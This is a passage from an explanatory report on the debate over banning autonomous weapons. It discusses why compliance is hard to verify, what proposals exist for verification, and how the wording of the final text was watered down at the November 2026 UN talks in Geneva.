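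The most difficult objection for supporters of a treaty is that nobody could verify compliance. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, opposed a global ban in its final report of 2021 because it thought that governments could not check one another's compliance and that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises. An owner could show an inspector a drone that waits for a person to press a button, then remove that requirement the next day with a software update. The commission did, however, want the United States, Russia and China to commit to letting only people authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

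Supporters can reply that most members appear to obey the Biological Weapons Convention even though it has no inspections. But the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep sealed electronic records of each attack, so that investigators could later confirm that a person had ordered it. Investigators might detect a violation from such records afterwards, but could not use them to predict what a drone would do in the next war.

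Stricter verification would also place a greater burden on civilians. To be confident that no company was writing forbidden software, inspectors would have to look inside the laboratories that write software for cars and delivery robots. A treaty that relied on records of attacks would spare those laboratories these inspections, but it would be easier for a determined cheat to evade. Governments that want to protect civilian research may therefore have to accept a treaty they can only partly verify.

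### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have been discussing these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called on the members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from that draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set the end of 2026 as the deadline for a deal.

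The members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin negotiating a set of rules, as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. About 100 states supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the central sentence changed during the week. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press gave a similar account of the outcome.

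| When | What the text would have members do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to clarify and codify existing law |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

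Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The final text gives members until 2028 to produce an agreement and leaves open whether that agreement will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically. Campaigners thought two more years of talks would let the weapons spread. Since any member can block a decision, the United States or Russia could still prevent binding rules in 2028.

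Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to make one elsewhere. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would not bind the Pentagon, so the American research that New wanted to protect could continue.
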